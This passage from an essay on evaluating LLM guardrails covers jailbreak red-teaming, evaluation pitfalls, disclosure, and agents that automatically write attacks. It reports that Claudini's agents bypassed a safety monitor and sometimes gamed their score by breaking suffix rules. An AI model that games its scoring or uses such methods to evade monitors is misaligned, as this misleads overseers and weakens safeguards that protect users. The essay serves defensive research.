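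OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal policies that its safeguards enforce. One part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under attack, or about 23 years on a single graphics processor. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. It may have tested Astra at least as much, because the Astra figure covers only part of the work and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI says its newer attackers also find more with the same computing power, so GPU-hours are even harder to compare than human hours.

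When testers have more access than ordinary users, a failed attack is stronger evidence that the safeguard works, because an ordinary user would have found the attack harder. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not how long someone without that access would need to find it.

### How expert time has changed

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the time needed to break some systems has risen sharply. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

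This comparison covers only two tests in one of the best-defended areas, so it doesn't describe a general trend. UK AISI stresses that progress is uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and attackers could often get answers to requests outside biology much more easily, even from the same model. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company puts into its safeguards seems to matter more.

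Cybersecurity results from 2026 are less encouraging than the seven-hour figure. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, the GPT-5.6 system card reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked in long tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks that UK AISI reported.

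*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much money, rather than time, it would take to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak, and costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

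These results may be consistent with UK AISI's quick successes against GPT-5.6, because the institute worked with OpenAI before launch and the leaderboard appeared after OpenAI had mitigated those attacks. FAR.AI's figure is also a lower bound for the attacks it tried. Its main advantage is that FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions, which is rarely true when companies report their own bounties.

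### What developers disclose about the attacker

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published a fair amount about the attackers they assume, but emphasize different things. The table compares Anthropic's two classifier papers with OpenAI's card for Astra.

| | Anthropic's classifier papers | GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Mainly non-experts seeking help with weapons | Novices to experts, including lone individuals, groups, states and insiders |
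| What testers know | The architecture; later also sample questions and grading checklists | For outside companies, which stage blocked a request; for internal testers, the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies |
| Effort | Hours and queries for bounty participants | GPU-hours for part of the internal search; no hours or queries for the four companies |
| Success | Detailed answers to a fixed list of questions | More forbidden tasks completed, with little loss of ability |

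OpenAI describes a wider range of attackers than Anthropic's papers do. Its cybersecurity threat model includes people who split a harmful project across sessions, accounts and products, and people who take over a trusted user's account. But the system card's description of its jailbreak tests gives no separate results for these two cases. Anthropic's papers give much better data on how hard the attackers tried.

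The Astra card also reports how well the model resists attackers who adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget, which avoids the ambiguity of a single success rate. However, these tests leave out the classifiers that protect the product, so they measure one layer of the defense.

For prompt injection, by contrast, the card reports an average over individual queries, with Astra resisting 99.79% of attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic tests prompt injection with outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty.

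SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested which biological requests the safeguards cover. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones. The card reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of harmless ones. Both sets of figures come from fixed prompts.

A safeguard's threat model also depends on who can access which version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A bounty on Fable therefore gives little evidence of what someone with access to Mythos could do.

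Developers and attackers can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's bounty for the earlier Claude Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a figure the technology blog XOOMAR repeated. Shortly after the model's release in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to stop, and a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity.

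## What a defense paper should state and test

Before LLM guardrails became common, researchers had already worked out most of what a defense paper should state and test. Later recommendations mostly add to a 2019 checklist, and some of the additions require substantial resources.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote the checklist for image classifiers. It lists severe flaws that can completely invalidate a paper's claims, including an imprecise threat model, a lack of adaptive attacks on the whole defense, and a failure to release the code and trained models.

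A paper can state its threat model in a paragraph, but good adaptive attacks can take weeks. Releasing code takes some work but saves other researchers much more. When Athalye and colleagues tested the 2018 image defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating their security.

Published code often doesn't run. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 papers on image defenses with public code but could reproduce only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. The 2019 checklist already listed an installation guide and a single command that runs the whole defense on an input.

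Some of the other items need little extra work and apply equally to guardrails:

- Run each attack on the undefended model too. If it fails there, its failure against the defense means nothing.
- Try any new attack on a defense that others have already broken, to check that the attack works.
- Double the number of steps the attack may take. If it then succeeds more often, the original test stopped too early. Against guardrails the success rate may keep rising for a long time, so a paper should report it at several budgets.
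- Count successes per request as well as per attack.

To see why the last item matters, let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $x$ and 0 if it fails. For $n$ requests,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a s(a,x)\;\ge\;\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(a,x)$$

The left side is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, and the right side is the success rate of the best single attack. If three attacks each succeed on a different 20% of requests, the left side is 60% and the right side is 20%. A real attacker can try all three, so 60% is the more useful figure, as long as the paper counts all three attacks toward the query budget.

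Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mindlessly. They expect that some useless defenses would satisfy every item, and point out that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses at the time, did not. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in a real evaluation, so the list is better at catching old mistakes than new ones.

### Additions for language models

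Nasr and colleagues broke 12 LLM defenses in 2025 and drew four lessons. One is that small static tests are misleading, because designers build defenses around known attacks while real attackers use new ones. The team reports that a defense that almost never fails on a public benchmark often fails quickly against a new attack.

Nasr and colleagues also consider automated attacks necessary but not sufficient. Such an attack can show that a defense isn't robust but can't prove that it is, so people with full details of how the defense works should attack it as well. The researchers recommend that academics who can't hire testers spend some time trying to break the defense by hand, then give others the code and an easy way to send it prompts. They also warn that automated judges make mistakes.

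*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the retitled conference version of their 2025 position paper, explains why the rules for image classifiers are hard to apply to language models, partly because a successful attack is hard to define. For example, if a user supplies harmful text and the model repeats it on request, a simple success criterion would count that as a jailbreak, even though it reveals no new weakness.

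Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. A paper can at least give the model version and the date. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for evaluations tied to a fixed model version and for attempt budgets chosen in advance.

The position paper argues mainly that progress has become hard to track, which is a weaker claim than its title. UK AISI's experts needed much longer to break some of the newer deployed systems, which suggests some progress on the best-defended topics.

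### Errors of automated judges

Most guardrail papers use a language model as a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with these judges. They are less accurate than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. Attackers can fool them. A judge may also miss the same things as the defense it evaluates.

Blind spots shared by the filter and the judge are a particular problem because they make a defense look better than it is. Suppose an output filter lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful answers, and a judge built from a similar model labels only ten of those 100 as harmful. The measured attack success rate would then be 1% instead of 10%.

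Researchers would not find this error by reading only the apparent successes, since the other 90 harmful answers are among the apparent failures. They therefore also need to read a sample of the answers the judge labeled harmless. Checking 100 of the 990 apparent failures would turn up about nine harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which guards against attackers who fool the judge.

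Human checks have limits as well. As Rando and colleagues note, people without expertise have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work.

### Small samples and small settings

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use fewer. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a defense with a 5% attack success rate from one with 10%, researchers would need to test each on about 430 requests.

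Technical settings can matter as much as sampling error. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient attack on text, against Llama-3.1-8B with slightly different setups:

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's conversation format, strict filtering of unusual tokens | 77% |
| The format supplied with a popular software library | 85% |
| Meta's format, weaker token filtering | 73–78% |
| Meta's format, model stored at lower numerical precision | 71% |
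| No system message | 47% |

A careful researcher might make any of these choices. If one paper reports 85% attack success without a defense and another reports 71% with one, the defense may have had no effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the attack with and without the defense, using the same code and settings.

Statistical checks are rare in AI evaluation generally. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

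Adding requests makes a result more precise but doesn't strengthen the attacker. A group that can run 10,000 queries might try 1,000 requests ten times each or 100 requests 100 times each. The first design gives a narrower confidence interval, but the second is more likely to expose a guardrail that fails under repeated attempts. Weak attacks have misled researchers far more than sampling error has, so a small group should usually choose the second design and report the wider interval.

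### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives papers a common vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the system is used.

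UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) describes a procedure in which companies first state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. They then list the safeguards, collect evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and write a justification that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it.

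The UK procedure covers safeguards that keep attackers off the service, which most academic papers ignore. It also allows for security to decline after release as people discover new jailbreaks. A company can retest every few months, but a research group that has moved on to its next project usually can't, so its paper should at least date its claims.

The procedure is less strict about openness than the 2019 checklist. AISI accepts that companies may withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties, and suggests publishing a redacted justification. This is reasonable for a deployed product, provided outside reviewers get the details they need to attack it.

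AISI's May 2025 follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The safety case uses red-teaming results to estimate how much effort attackers would need, which is more informative about the risk than a success rate on a fixed list.

### A threat-model statement

A guardrail paper can cover most of these points in a one-page statement with eight fields. The table shows a completed statement for the invented filter described at the beginning, which let through ten of 1,000 published jailbreak prompts. It also suggests a stronger test.

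| Field | What to state | The 1% filter as tested | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the attacker can read, send or change, and in which version | Text only | Text only for the chatbot, weights for the filter |
| Knowledge | What they know about the defense, and what stays secret | Unaware of the filter | The paper and the code |
| Feedback | What they learn from each attempt | None that they use | The answer, or a notice that the filter blocked the prompt |
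| Budget | Attempts per question, and computing power | One attempt | 1,000 attempts, unlimited offline computing |
| Turns | Messages per conversation, and how many the monitor reads | One | Up to ten |
| Accounts | How many they have, and what triggers a ban | Not stated | One, without bans; count the flags |
| Success criterion | What counts as success, and who decides | A forbidden answer; judge not stated | A detailed answer, with human checks on the judge |
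| False positive rate | The share of harmless requests blocked, and where they came from | Not measured | Measured on 3,000 ordinary requests |

The original result holds only for an attacker who doesn't know about the filter and tries each question once. Nobody measured how many harmless requests the filter blocks, so we also don't know whether it is usable.

Measuring that is cheap, since each harmless request needs only one query. If the filter wrongly blocks a share $p$ of harmless requests, the chance that it blocks none of $n$ is

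$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

If a filter wrongly blocks a small fraction $p$ of harmless requests, the chance that it blocks none of $n$ such requests is about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. A filter that blocks none of 3,000 harmless requests therefore has a false positive rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The requests should resemble the service's real traffic, and a separate set should contain harmless questions that sound dangerous.

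The stronger attack test could use 100 questions instead of 1,000, with at most 1,000 attempts per question. At 0.05 cents per query, roughly what UK AISI's researchers paid in their attack on Anthropic's classifier, 100,000 single-message attempts would cost $50. Longer conversations, new prompts and judging would cost extra, probably much more than $50.

A defense paper should report turns and accounts in separate fields because researchers rarely test attacks that last beyond one session. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up in an agent's memory across sessions. A prompt-injection paper should also state which data the attacker controls and whether the attacker knows the user's request.

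### Self-testing and narrow claims

Researchers have little reason to try hard to break their own work. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had already faced adaptive attacks from their designers. Carlini and colleagues say designers must completely change their frame of mind after building a defense, and quote Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". This is good advice, but readers can't check whether designers followed it.

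A defense paper could record the effort spent attacking its defense so that readers can check it. For example, it might report that two people spent 20 hours each, tried 14 ideas and reached a 12% success rate with the best one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that evaluations stayed weak partly because attack papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, so their own paper also describes the hypotheses that failed. It is better still to have an outsider attack the defense, and a small group could arrange this by agreeing with another group to test each other's defenses.

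A strict standard might also lead researchers to overlook defenses that would stop ordinary attackers. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the 2020 guidelines with greatly reducing the number of low-quality defenses that gain attention, but it gives no count. It is also hard to tell how many useful ideas were lost along with them.

The best reply is to narrow the claim instead of lowering the standard. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still see practical value in filters that block unsophisticated attackers. A paper can honestly claim that a lightweight filter stops copied prompts, whether or not stronger attackers are realistic. But reviewers would have to accept such claims. If they reward only papers that promise general robustness, authors will keep promising it.

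### Publishing attacks

Attack papers can help attackers, but Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their results would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. Their argument is convincing for publishing the finding that a defense fails, but less so for publishing working prompts, which most readers don't need.

Researchers can reduce the risk by warning the designers first. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the teams before submitting their paper and offered them code or adversarial examples. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how to adapt software companies' bug disclosure practices to AI safeguards. One difficulty is that a software company can usually fix a bug within weeks, while a jailbreak may have no complete fix. In that case, researchers can publish what access and effort the attack needed,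 and give the attack itself only to the developer and other testers.

### Whether AI can run the adaptive attacks

Cost is the most serious objection for small groups. According to Beyer and colleagues, PAIR, one of the cheaper automated attacks, needs up to 60 replies per request from each of the target, attacker and judge models. Testing one defense with this attack on 430 requests can take about 77,000 replies. Skilled human attackers are expensive too.

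In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. That conclusion was reasonable for fixed attack programs, but it does not rule out an AI agent that reads about a defense and writes a new program to attack it.

*AutoAdvExBench* tested this in March 2025. Each agent received an image defense's paper and code and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises, but on only 13% of 51 real implementations. The best agent on the real ones reached 21%. Giving the agents a published paper that explained how to break the defense didn't help significantly, so understanding the attack was apparently not the only obstacle; research code is also often messy and poorly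 documented.

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack methods and a program that scored new ones. The agent wrote a variant, tested it, looked at the result and tried again, about 100 times. It was working to improve the search algorithm rather than writing jailbreak prompts itself.

| Target | Best earlier method | Best agent-written method |
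|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open-weight monitor: label a harmful query as safe | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection: print a fixed word | 82% | 100% |

The figures for the monitor come from 40 queries that the agent had not seen. The 80% is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the version that scored highest on those 40, but a second, independent run reached 75%. An attacker who gets past the monitor still needs an answer from the model behind it to complete the jailbreak.

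The attack on Meta-SecAlign was not adaptive in the usual sense. The agent developed its method without using Meta-SecAlign, working on three unrelated models with random strings as targets. A better general-purpose optimizer was enough for the attack to succeed, which suggests that earlier tests with the same type of attack were too weak.

*Claudini* proposes attacks by research agents as the minimum that any new defense should withstand. These attacks need only modest computing power. Testing the monitor took $3\times10^{17}$ operations per query. A graphics processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 12 minutes per query, or a little over eight hours for all 40. Running the agent itself costs extra, but a university group could afford this far more easily than a public competition with prizes.

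The method has several limitations:

- It needs the target's weights, so it can't directly test a closed model.
- The agents mostly recombined and tuned published ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks.
- They sometimes gamed the score. One run started to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed and to search for lucky random seeds, which improved its results in development but not on new queries.

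Someone therefore has to supervise the agents and keep some test requests hidden from them. The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest available, so current agents would probably do better.

*Claudini* states that its attacks have little potential for serious misuse because they require the model's weights. That reason is weaker for a monitor like GPT-OSS-Safeguard, whose weights anyone can download. If a company puts it in front of a chatbot, an attacker can prepare prompts against it offline.

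Automated attacks also work without access to the model's weights, as AutoDojo's rewritten prompt injections showed. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses, five of which had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini. The automated attacker succeeded more often than the fixed attacks against all five except Progent.

Cost is therefore a much weaker excuse for leaving out automated adaptive attacks than it was in 2020. It still limits how many skilled people can attack a defense, and no one has yet shown that AI agents can replace them. Nasr and colleagues also warn against treating automated attacks as a target for defenses. If designers revise a guardrail until one particular agent fails to break it, they have fitted the guardrail to that agent, much as earlier designers fitted theirs to a list of known prompts.
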